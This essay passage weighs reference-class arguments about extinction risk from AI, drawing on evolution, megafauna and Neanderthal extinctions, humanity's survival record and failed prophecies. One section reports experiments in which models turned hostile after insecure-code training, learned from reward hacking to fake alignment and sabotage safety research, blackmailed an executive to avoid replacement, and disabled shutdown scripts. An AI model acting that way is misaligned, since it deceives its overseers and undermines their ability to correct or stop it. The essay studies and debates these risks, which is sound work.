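The argument assumes only that the relationship between a selection process and the motives it creates is similar in animals and machines. It doesn't depend on AI inheriting any human or animal desire, so Pinker's point about alpha males doesn't apply.

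Pope, who argued that AI training wastes much less learning than evolution did, denies that similarity. Evolution trained human behaviour only indirectly. It shaped genes, the genes built a brain with its own system of rewards, and the brain did most of the learning. Pope cautiously assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. None of the brain's rewards is for reproductive success as such, and evolution doesn't correct a person who starts learning the wrong thing.

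An AI developer who wanted to copy evolution's arrangement would have to create a learning system whose rewards left out everything the developer cared about, give it about a billion times more learning than the process that designed it, and then leave it alone. Pope thinks no sane developer would do this. He considers the gap between human desires and genetic success a predictable result of evolution's peculiar methods, and writes that human evolution "is not an allegory or a warning."

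He also rejects the usual picture of people as trained by evolution in the Stone Age and then placed in the modern world. Brains keep learning throughout life, and someone born today has a new brain that has learned from modern surroundings since birth. The difference between ancient and modern behaviour is therefore a difference between two training runs, not an example of one trained system behaving differently when its surroundings change.

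Pope's account of the mechanism is convincing, and it removes the strongest reason for expecting AI to diverge from its training as completely as humans diverged from theirs. But the sweetener example still holds. Evolution did build the brain's response to sweetness, and sweetness later stopped being a reliable stand-in for energy. Developers also use stand-ins. They may reward a program for passing a set of tests when they want one that works, or reward an answer that a human rater likes when they want an honest one. They can correct a bad stand-in far sooner than evolution could, if they notice it.

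Language models also differ from our ancestors in what they can aim for. No early human could have aimed to spread genes, because nobody had the idea of a gene. A language model has read a great deal about what developers want from AI, so it could adopt their actual goal. But it could also use that knowledge to work out how developers grade it, and aim for a good grade instead.

### What have trained models done?

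Pope wants forecasters to rely on evidence from AI systems themselves. Much of the most relevant evidence appeared after he wrote in 2023, and not all of it supports his side. He expected that training a model on a behaviour would mainly lead it to do similar things in similar situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it expressed hostile or harmful views in about a fifth of its answers, for example that AI should enslave humans. Another copy trained on the same flawed code did not change in this way when the examples included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as teaching computer security. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of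 character would write such code.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in late 2025 under more realistic conditions. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to pretend to share its developers' aims and to sabotage safety research. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since the developers rewarded a stand-in for good work and got motives they had not intended. The change also happened in weeks, in a system researchers could examine and retrain.

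In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies as email assistants in fictional firms. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models resorted to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of the runs in one version. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the percentages don't indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use. The results still count against Pinker's assumption that a system without an evolutionary past would have no reason to resist its makers.

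The nonprofit Palisade Research asked models to solve simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown program. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then examined a version of the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. The models seem to have treated shutdown as an obstacle to the work, much as Russell's robot would. Pinker was therefore right that an AI need not have a drive to survive, but it can resist shutdown without one, as his critics argued.

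These experiments can't establish what a much more capable system would want, but for current models they are better evidence about motives than anything in the fossil record, because researchers can change one feature of the training and see what happens. MacDiarmid's team changed the training instructions for the model that learned to cheat, telling it that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour did not appear. Natural selection doesn't work through instructions, so nobody could have learned of this remedy by studying animals.

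## How often do species die out when a more capable one arrives?

The more-capable-species argument often starts with gorillas. In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that other animals are stronger or better armed than people, but people have cleverer brains. As a result, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He reasons that if machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, our fate would depend on the machines.

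Bostrom's comparison to gorillas is about control, since gorillas still exist. Others argue from extinctions. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a forum post, relies on the large mammals that died out soon after humans reached new continents.

Neither example shows how often this happens. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about power-seeking AI, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never decided the fate of mice. A base rate has to include the intelligent newcomers that did little harm as well as the one that did a great deal.

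### Freitas-Groff's count

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist, tried to do this in 2023 for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Cotra had made her forecast. The contest sought essays that might change the foundation's views about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. His essay, one of 135 entries, won a second prize of $37,500, and Pope's essay on evolution won a first prize (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning essays. Freitas-Groff called his work a rough, non-academic exercise and meant the results as priors for readers to adjust. In replies to comments, he said his own final estimates were higher than the priors.

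He gave more weight to newly capable species and genera (groups of closely related species) than to his other reference classes. The following are his main figures for the losses they cause, before he applied any time limit.

| Animals at risk | Share lost | Per great ape | Per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genera of large mammals, after humans arrived | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Species of large mammals, after humans arrived | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
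| Large and medium-sized mammals, after humans arrived | 34% | 4% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over the next century | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Island birds, for each new mammal predator | 0.6% | – | – |
| Island birds, for each new mammal herbivore | 0% | – | – |

The island figures are for mammals that people introduced. These animals were not necessarily cleverer than the birds, but they arrived suddenly with abilities the local species had never faced. Predators slightly raised each bird species' chance of extinction, and plant-eaters did not raise it.

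The two right-hand columns adjust for humans being exceptional. There are eight living species of great ape, including us, and about 450 species of primate. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the others has driven another species to extinction, so he divides the human toll by eight or 450 to estimate the toll of a typical great ape or primate species. For genera, he divides by four or 72.

The fifty-year average of 6.69% given earlier is the weighted arithmetic mean of estimates that run from 0 to 67%. Their weighted geometric mean is only 0.524%. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, which a few large figures can pull up. The geometric mean, which he calculates from odds, gives very small figures much more influence. For the pair 50% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 25% and the geometric one about 3%. (A more detailed part of the same document gives 8.24% and 0.907% for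 the two fifty-year averages.)

Both averages depend heavily on the adjustment for exceptionality. Dividing by 450 treats every species of lemur as a test of what happens when a more intelligent being arrives. An AI that could run factories and design weapons would resemble humans much more than lemurs, so a doomer can fairly reject the division. Freitas-Groff himself says that AI might be more dangerous to us than we were to other animals, because the one species to cause so many extinctions is probably also the most intelligent. But without the division, the high figures all describe the effects of a single species, and nobody can tell from one case how typical it is.

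### Which animals did humans wipe out?

The figure for humans also depends on which species you count. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the losses of large land animals over roughly the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more, 46 died out, including giant ground sloths and many relatives of the elephant. The eleven survivors are three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. Very few mammal species weighing between one and nine kilograms disappeared, and there were few losses among plants and invertebrates. No other extinction in the past 66 million years fell so heavily on large animals.

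Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause and that climate mattered little. The losses came at very different times in different places and occurred in every kind of environment from the Arctic to the tropics. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, relies on an older review, from 2006, that gives climate a larger role and attributes most of the losses in Eurasia to it. Even on that account, humans set off the extinctions in much of the world. At the normal rate of extinction, about 4% of species would have died out over 40,000 years, but 34% of large and medium-sized mammal species did.

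People are hard to place on this scale. Palaeontologists commonly count animals above 45 kilograms as megafauna, which includes most human adults. We also breed slowly, as the animals that died out tended to. But large animals usually live at low densities, and there are more than eight billion of us. Body size mattered to hunters because they were looking for meat, so it may not affect the threat from a machine.

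The pattern across continents is more useful. According to Freitas-Groff, 62% to 80% of large mammals died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where humans or their ancestors had lived for far longer. The usual explanation is that African and Eurasian animals had time to evolve defences as human hunting improved. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with AI takeoff speed, because people would have less time to adapt if AI improved suddenly.

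The parallel is good, but either side could use it. People are living alongside AI as it develops, as the African animals did with humans, and they can change their laws and security practices in years, while a species needs many generations to evolve a new defence. But the African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, and several species still died out, including an elephant and a giant buffalo.

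### How do 40,000 years fit into fifty?

Humans took tens of thousands of years to do this damage, so a fifty-year estimate needs a way to convert human time into AI time. Freitas-Groff uses two. In the first, AI acts no faster than a biological species, and he counts no extinctions comparable to human-caused ones in its first fifty years. In the second, the pace depends on computation. He uses Cotra's forecasts to estimate that within fifty years AI would perform as much computation as all the humans who lived up to the time of the extinctions, so he counts all the human-caused extinctions. The 67% at the top of the fifty-year range therefore depends on the assumption that an AI could do in fifty years what took humans about 40,000.

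Computation is a doubtful measure of how long an extinction would take. Mammoth hunters were limited by the time it took to cross continents and raise children, not by how fast they could think, and the herds shrank over many generations. An AI might be able to plan very quickly, but it would have its own delays, such as building power stations and robots, and we can't estimate how long those would take by counting arithmetic operations.

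*things usually end slowly*, a forum post about past extinctions and collapses, suggests that a forecaster should expect any ending to take a long time. One reader replied that the better comparison is with the damage human technology can do, which has grown dramatically. That seems right, but it replaces the evidence from extinct species, such as mammoths, with evidence about weapons.

### Did each human species wipe out the one before it?

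Extinct humans may be a better comparison than mammoths. A reader of Freitas-Groff's document suggested that AI would compete with us for more of the same resources, as *Homo sapiens* did with other kinds of human. Scott Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* contains the most provocative version of this comparison. It responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that society should go ahead anyway.

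Alexander writes that a sapient species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when *Australopithecus* gave rise to *Homo habilis* and *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. By that count, the base rate of extinction is about 100%. He offered this as a reply to anyone who argues that a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have all failed to kill humanity. He didn't believe the result, and put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He was showing how easily people can answer one reference class with another that supports the opposite conclusion, which is known as "reference class tennis".

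The count is still worth testing because people make the argument seriously. A comment on the palaeontology post says that humans displaced and wiped out every other large-brained, upright ape since our line split from the chimpanzees', and that AI will probably do the same to us if it competes with us.

One problem is that an ancestor species can disappear without anyone killing it. If a population of *Homo habilis* changed over many generations until scientists would call its members *Homo erectus*, the older species ended even though the population never died out. Steinhardt notes that we might not want to call this a catastrophe. Where a new species branched off and the old one survived, replacement could be very slow. *Homo erectus* was still living on Java a little over 100,000 years ago, long after *Homo sapiens* had appeared in Africa.

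Time alone also accounts for many of the disappearances. Steinhardt puts the normal rate at about one extinction per species per million years. At that rate, a species has a 63% chance of dying out within one million years and a 95% chance within three million, whether or not a more intelligent relative arrives. Most of the early species in Alexander's sequence lived well over a million years ago, so their absence today is weak evidence that their successors destroyed them.

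Freitas-Groff also looked into extinct humans and arrived at a much lower figure. He thought that perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, the Neanderthals, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, or roughly 6%. He found the case for *Homo floresiensis*, a very small human from the Indonesian island of Flores, much weaker. From what he had read, climate change was the best-supported cause of most of the other extinctions. He considered all this too uncertain to include in the document, but it persuaded him to give the species class more weight.

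His denominator has the opposite fault to Alexander's count. Most of the 18 species were gone before *Homo sapiens* could have harmed them, so their extinctions aren't evidence of how dangerous we were. Only a handful of other human groups were still alive when our species spread across Eurasia, including the Neanderthals, the Denisovans (a related group in Asia) and the people of Flores, and all of them are gone. This count comes closest to supporting Alexander's 100%, provided that *Homo sapiens* caused the extinctions.

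### What happened to the Neanderthals?

Researchers know by far the most about the Neanderthals, but still disagree about why they disappeared. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from about 400,000 years ago until sometime between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, soon after modern humans spread across Eurasia. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, from 2025, sorts the explanations, more than one of which could be true, into four groups: the weakness of small populations, environmental change, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding.

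Neanderthals already had very little genetic variety when modern humans settled in Europe. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 samples of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Earlier Neanderthals belonged to several branches, but nearly all the late ones belonged to a single branch that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in south-western France. The most likely explanation is that the population shrank, perhaps because of the climate, and then spread out again from a small remnant.

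Climate could also have harmed Neanderthals by dividing them. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* describes how scattered groups may have become stuck in worsening areas, unable to reach better land or find mates elsewhere. The study treats direct fighting between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* as unproven, but says *Homo sapiens* could have taken the best places to live. It also cites the ecological principle that two species can't share exactly the same niche indefinitely. Freitas-Groff noticed that this principle resembles some arguments about AI, but thought the principle had little empirical support.

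Interbreeding makes it unclear whether the Neanderthals died out at all. The first draft of their nuclear genome, published in 2010, showed that people outside Africa today have some Neanderthal ancestry. Earlier studies had seemed to show no interbreeding. *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* recounts how Svante Pääbo's team compared a short stretch of Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA with that of living people and found that it lay outside the range of human variation. Modern humans and Neanderthals had been meeting for a long time. *Reconstructing contact and a potential interbreeding geographical zone* dates repeated departures from Africa over at least 200,000 years, and Fotiadou and colleagues cite evidence that an early group of modern humans passed genes to the Neanderthals.

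In the genetic dilution model, the extreme version of this idea, small groups of modern humans keep arriving and having children with the locals until hardly anything distinctively Neanderthal remains, with no massacre and no great advantage on either side. Freitas-Groff does not count absorption as extinction, and he is right not to when forecasting AI, because people and machines can't have children together. If absorption explains most of the Neanderthals' disappearance, they are not an example of a more capable species killing off a less capable one.

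If competition with modern humans drove the Neanderthals extinct, they are the most worrying case in the record, since their brains were about as large as ours and they had survived in a harsh climate for hundreds of thousands of years. But their population was small and fragmented, which makes them a poor match for humanity today, though perhaps a better one for humanity after a nuclear war or a pandemic.

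### Could AI do what human hunters did?

Most predators never wipe out their prey. Steinhardt explains that the better a predator gets, the more strongly evolution favours prey that can escape it. If the prey becomes scarce, the predators starve, which gives the prey a chance to recover. The same feedback limits diseases, because a germ that kills too many of its hosts runs out of animals to infect.

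Humans escaped both limits. They entered places where the animals had never met anything like them, and they ate so many kinds of food that they could hunt one species to extinction and live on others. They also cooperated, used tools, set fires, and brought dogs, pigs and rats. Steinhardt concludes that a newcomer is dangerous when its victims have had no chance to adapt to it and when it can multiply without them.

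AI already meets part of this description because it is new, can copy itself, and can adapt far faster than any animal. But it can't yet multiply without people, who make the chips and keep the power stations running. Pinker's reply to the doomers, that machines have a reason to keep people alive, depends on this and would no longer hold if robots could do those jobs. So the record of extinctions suggests watching for whether AI could maintain and expand its own hardware without human help.

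Hunting is a poor model, since an AI has no use for our meat. Freitas-Groff answers that hunting, disease and overharvesting are all cases of a species expanding into an environment and using it without regard to its neighbours, and that an AI could do the same. This is true, but so broad that it leaves out the details that determined which species survived. Habitat loss is a closer match. It is the largest cause of extinctions today, according to the research Steinhardt uses, and people who clear a forest usually have nothing against the animals in it. The instrumental motives that most doomers expect of AI would likewise do harm without hostility, but only an AI that controlled much of the physical world could act on them.

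In Scientific American, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that works on national security, describes a project that set out to test the hypothesis that no AI scenario would conclusively threaten extinction, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. Adaptability and large numbers are real advantages over mammoths and most other extinct animals. Being dispersed helps less against something that can spread just as widely, as humans did.

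The greatest difference is that humans are building AI, whereas mammoths did not build humans. AI developers have imperfect control over the goals their systems learn, and they can test and retrain them. Freitas-Groff mentions this as a reason his figures could be too high. They could also be too low, he says, because an AI might be far more intelligent than any animal and able to improve itself. He leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, but has no strong view.

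### Survival without control

Freitas-Groff was surprised to find AI control of resources much more likely than human extinction. Averaged across all his reference classes, his fifty-year estimates are about 16% for the share of resources that AI controls and just under 4% for extinction. In the species class, the resource estimate is slightly lower than the extinction estimate, at 5.99% compared with 6.69%, so the gap comes from the other classes. For the species-class resource estimate, he started with measures such as the half of the world's land that people use and the 4% of animal biomass made up of humans and their domestic animals. He then adjusted for time and for human exceptionality and took a weighted arithmetic mean.

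The gap comes from his other reference classes. Governments and companies hold a large share of the world's wealth, and AI has a large share of the future economy in simple projections. Threats such as asteroids, however, have tiny chances of killing everyone, and major inventions transform society far more often than they could plausibly end it.

His measure of control is meant to capture how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do. That could be a great deal even if the systems follow human instructions, so the measure is not the probability that people lose control, either. When a reader asked about this, he guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future, though he called the terms of his guess rough and nebulous.

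The animal record offers better evidence that species decline more often than they die out. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman et al., 2023) used DNA to estimate the past populations of 139 large species that are still alive, and found declines in 91% of them. It also estimated that the total number of large animals fell by 92% to 95% over the past 50,000 years. A table of extinctions would count all 139 species as survivors, even though most of them lost much of their population.

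Some species have recovered, and a few have benefited greatly from humans. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s Europe's beavers and bison have each increased more than 160-fold and its wolves about 19-fold, largely because people became more willing to tolerate them. Dogs and cattle spread around the world because people found them useful. The Indian aurochs, a wild ox, survives only as domestic cattle, which people keep under their control because the animals are useful.

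Brennan-Marquez draws a more hopeful lesson from bees. A clever bee might reasonably have feared the rise of humans, but humans need pollination and can't easily replace it, so they have reason to look after bees. An AI might likewise find that people are worth keeping. How safe this would make us depends on how useful we would be to the AI and how easily it could replace us, as people replaced working horses with engines.

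## What do humanity's long survival and past false alarms show?

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years and have survived everything they invented, and past predictions of the end of the world have all been wrong. People who doubt that AI will kill us often cite one of these facts, whereas doomers cite the extinction of the mammoths. All three facts support a low estimate of the risk, but how low depends on the reasoning used to get from the fact to a number.

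### From long survival to a yearly risk

Suppose humanity faces the same small chance of extinction, *r*, every year. Its chance of surviving *T* years is then *e*^(−*rT*), where *e* is about 2.718. If *r* were high, we would probably have died out long ago, so our survival is evidence that *r* is low.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this formula to put an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together. The limit covers dangers nobody has thought of, because humanity has survived those too, whereas adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known causes would leave them out.

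| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of lasting 200,000 years | Chance of extinction in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | under one in a million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 0.01% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the first rate as almost impossible and the second as unlikely. If they count from the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the upper limit on the yearly risk becomes ten times lower, and even 1 in 870,000 looks unlikely. The 10% in the table is the chance of surviving this long if the yearly risk is 1 in 87,000. It is not the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on what you believed before looking at the record.

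The extinction rates of other species offer a check on this limit. If the yearly extinction risk *r* is constant, a species lasts 1/*r* years on average. The higher fossil estimates for mammals, about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, imply an average lifetime of about 560,000 years, and a lower estimate of 0.4 implies 2.5 million. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a similar background rate for all vertebrates, two extinctions per 10,000 species per century. Human-like species typically lasted about 970,000 years, after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. These figures imply a natural extinction risk of 0.004% to 0.02% per century, well below the limit.

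Frequent large volcanic eruptions are consistent with this, because an eruption can be very large without killing everyone. By one estimate, eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years, so our survival would be extremely unlikely if each one killed everybody. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and most of the great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. A species as widespread as ours is hard to wipe out. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves.

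### Why the limit doesn't cover AI

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it offers no guarantee about new ones.

The same formula sets only a weak limit when the record is short. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. A yearly extinction risk of 2.8% would have given us a 10% chance of surviving this long, so by the standard that produced 1 in 87,000 for natural causes, survival alone can't rule out any yearly risk below 2.8%. At 2.8% a year, the chance of extinction over the next century would be 94%. Almost everyone thinks the risk from nuclear weapons is lower than that, but because of what they know about weapons and governments, not because of the length of the record. For an AI more capable than people, *T* is zero, so the formula sets no limit.

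Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that man-made extinction risks are already well above natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would end in nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one in a thousand nuclear wars would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider almost impossible for natural causes. The one in a thousand is an assumption, so the calculation only illustrates how easily a new danger could exceed natural ones.

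Freitas-Groff gives a reason to expect AI to differ from an asteroid. Killing every human by accident is difficult, but a system that pursues goals could look for the survivors. He therefore thinks the tiny probabilities for known extinction threats are probably too low as a guide to AI. This is a fair point about an AI with a reason to want people gone, but we can't learn from humanity's survival record whether an AI would have one.

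The writer Freddie deBoer argues from humanity's long history that we shouldn't expect an apocalypse, a sudden technological transformation, or any other dramatic event to fall within our own lifetimes. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander's reply, quotes his reasoning. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and may last another 50,000, while a lucky person lives for 100, so one lifetime is one three-thousandth of the total.

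This reasoning works only if we ignore what we know about the period we live in. A year picked at random from the past 250,000 would almost certainly have no writing, electricity or computers. The chance of building dangerous machines is higher now than its average over human history, because for nearly all of that history nobody could build a machine. Somebody in 1940 could have used the same fraction to dismiss the atomic bomb.

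### Could we have observed anything else?

Nobody can look back on a past in which humanity died out. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" and argued that ignoring them leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Humanity's long survival may therefore be weak evidence that the risk is low. A similar worry arises when people ask whether evolution would produce intelligence a second time.

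Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that a species can't study its own past until it has taken some further step, such as inventing writing or science. If humans typically died out within a thousand years and the step typically took a million, very few populations would ever take it. Those that did would have taken it after about a thousand years, because the slower ones would already be dead, so they would look back on a much shorter history than ours. In the simplest version of this model, where the step is equally likely to come at any time, correcting for selection raises the limit by less than a factor of two.

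The correction is serious only if the step needs a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years. In that case, every species able to ask the question would see a long past, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Development evidently could proceed at very different speeds.

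Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction for selection effects is needed. He imagines Jill, a Martian whose own planet is perfectly safe, studying Earth. She learns that humans have lasted 200,000 years and reasonably concludes that their risk of extinction is low. Her existence never depended on their survival, so no selection effect can distort her reasoning. A human called Jack knows the same facts about Earth's history. He and Jill differ only in who they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate of the extinction rate.

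He also thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues went wrong in the earlier model by assuming that humans reach the scientific stage, which left out the evidence that reaching it provides. We know that humans have survived for *T* years and have developed science by now. If *F* is the chance of developing science within that time, given survival, the chance of both is *F* × *e*^(−*rT*). Because *F* doesn't depend on the extinction rate *r*, it cancels when we compare one rate with another, which leaves the original formula.

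Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and Thomas acknowledges that his conclusion depends on contested choices. The dispute has little practical effect for natural risks, since changing such a small risk by a factor of two hardly matters.

Some doomers could still argue that past good luck is a reason to worry. *A pin and a balloon* suggests that a world which survived by luck may be unusually fragile when something new happens to it. For instance, a climate tipping point might lie 4°C above the average rather than 40°C. But this argument needs evidence that we survived by luck, and if Thomas is right, a long and quiet past is evidence against that.

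### Counting the inventions that didn't kill us

A critic of the doomers may prefer to count the many alarming technologies that people have invented and survived, because survival since the Stone Age isn't evidence about new technology. Freitas-Groff turns this record into a probability with a standard method for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

He begins with what statisticians call a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. In effect, it treats the forecaster as having already seen half an extinction and half a survival before looking at any evidence, so the estimate starts at 50%. Each invention that people survive adds one to the survivals. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

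0.5 / (*n* + 1).

One harmless invention lowers the estimate to 25%, and nine lower it to 5%. To find *n*, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. He did the counting in three ways, with these results for the fifty years after an invention appears. (The counts are the ones his estimates imply.)

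| What counts as a case | Cases | Estimated chance of extinction | Rate that would make this record a 1-in-100 fluke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Each distinct category of threatening invention | 9 | 5% | 40% |
| Inventions as alarming as some emerging technologies are now | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

For the last row, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk and assumed the same share of past inventions would have looked as threatening in their day.

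All the rows use the same history, but the estimate changes tenfold depending on whether a forecaster counts every new weapon separately or puts them all in one category. The last column is more sobering because even if each category of dangerous invention had a 40% chance of killing everyone, there would still be a 1% chance of surviving nine of them. Surviving nine categories makes a 40% risk look unlikely, but it is far from enough to show that the risk is below one in a thousand.

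"We survived every previous technology" is therefore a weaker argument for complacency than it sounds. Freitas-Groff's weighted average for this class is 3.94%, not far below the 6.69% he gets from newly capable species. The formula would produce 0.12%, the figure that the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptical group gave for AI, only if there had been about 416 threatening inventions.

The starting assumption also strongly affects the estimate, because the data contain no extinctions to correct it. Starting with every possible extinction rate equally likely gives 1/(*n* + 2) instead, which is 1.2% for 81 inventions and 9.1% for nine, almost double the figures in the table. Freitas-Groff thinks his own estimates are too high for a forecast based on past cases. A 50% starting point is very pessimistic, and the method ignores everything else we know, such as how long humanity has lasted.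 He suggests treating the estimates as something like an upper limit.

That is sensible for an ordinary invention, but it assumes that AI has the same chance of causing extinction as the other inventions on the list. Those were all tools that did nothing unless somebody used them. If AI remains a tool, the list is a good guide and the true risk is probably lower than the formula's estimate. If AI becomes able to plan and act for itself, the estimate would be unreliable however many harmless tools were on the list.

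### The class of failed prophecies

A third way to get a low probability is to count past warnings. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, a user called taw asked why people who admired the outside view also believed that superhuman AI would soon transform the world. Taw put that belief in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which taw considered huge, with a success rate of 0%. Readers could accept a very low probability, as taw did, find another class that gave AI a higher one, or explain why the outside view fails for such questions.

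Even if every past prophecy has failed, the next one could still come true. After a thousand failures, the formula for inventions would give it a 0.05% chance. But a thousand preachers working from the same scripture are closer to one case than to a thousand, and nobody had compiled a list of the prophecies. One commenter asked for a data set of past long-range forecasts about science and technology, and added that giving an idea a 5% chance is contradicted only if such ideas succeed much less often than that.

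Another commenter, Roko, asked why reference classes work at all. Roko proposed that things that look alike often have the same hidden causes, and that these causes determine what happens next. Prophecies of the Last Judgment and warnings about AI look alike because both predict the end of the world. The failure of the prophecies counts heavily against the warnings if both come from an old human liking for stories about the end, but much less if the warnings come from watching machines improve.

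Ryan Briggs took the first view in *The AI Messiah* (2022), arguing that the case for AI risk closely resembles a secular messianic prophecy. A reader replied that shortly before European invaders destroyed their civilization, the Aztecs could have noted that every earlier prophecy of doom had failed. Many other peoples suffered sudden invasion by an enemy with better technology. Those invasions are closer to what doomers fear than a religious apocalypse is, and they left survivors to record them. But they seldom killed everyone, so they are better evidence about losing control than about extinction.

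Secular predictions are a fairer test. In the discussion below taw's post, Yudkowsky asked how often anyone had successfully predicted twenty years ahead by picking a convenient reference class. A commenter, Larks, answered with past fears that the world would run out of coal in the 1890s, of food in the 1960s and later of oil. Each time the details supported the alarm, but someone who ignored them and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted that the economy would keep growing by 2% or 3% a year. Yudkowsky accepted these as good examples of long-range forecasting with the outside view, but suspected that Larks had picked them because the forecasts would have been right. Larks conceded that the Industrial Revolution might be a counterexample. This is a problem for the argument because the growth rule only works for periods after the Industrial Revolution.

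### Recht's comparison with the population bomb

In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (November 2026) updates the argument by comparing AI doomers' forecasts with two famous warnings about population. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer simulation, World3, to forecast environmental collapse. Recht thinks all of these forecasts extend an exponential curve until something terrible happens, and that charts and simulations give them an "illusory objectivity".

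Ehrlich was badly wrong. The famines he predicted never came, and the world's population has grown from three and a half billion when he wrote to over eight billion now, according to HumanProgress, a website that argues for optimism about human progress and likens Yudkowsky to Ehrlich. *The Limits to Growth* is a less clear failure, because it predicted that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that deadline is still decades away.

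Recht also objects on political grounds. Drawing on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, he argues that putting numbers on a danger turns a public choice into a technical one and shuts out people who aren't experts. A forecast can do this whether or not it is accurate, so his objection is a reason to be careful about who decides what to do, but it doesn't justify lowering the probability.

Recht's last argument makes the AI forecasts look more credible than Ehrlich's. He says that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because their writers took them from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives whose companies are spending trillions of dollars to make them come true. If he is right about where the scenarios come from, their prediction that machines will become very powerful is more likely to come true than Ehrlich's prediction of famine, which nobody was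 spending trillions to bring about and which depended on people failing to react. But the companies' plans do not make the predicted doom, in which the machines then turn on people, any more likely.

### Two replies to the record of failure

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* gives the first reply, that nobody survives to record a correct prediction of extinction. "For all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job," the post says, because whatever the true risk, people can only look back on the predictions of extinction that failed.

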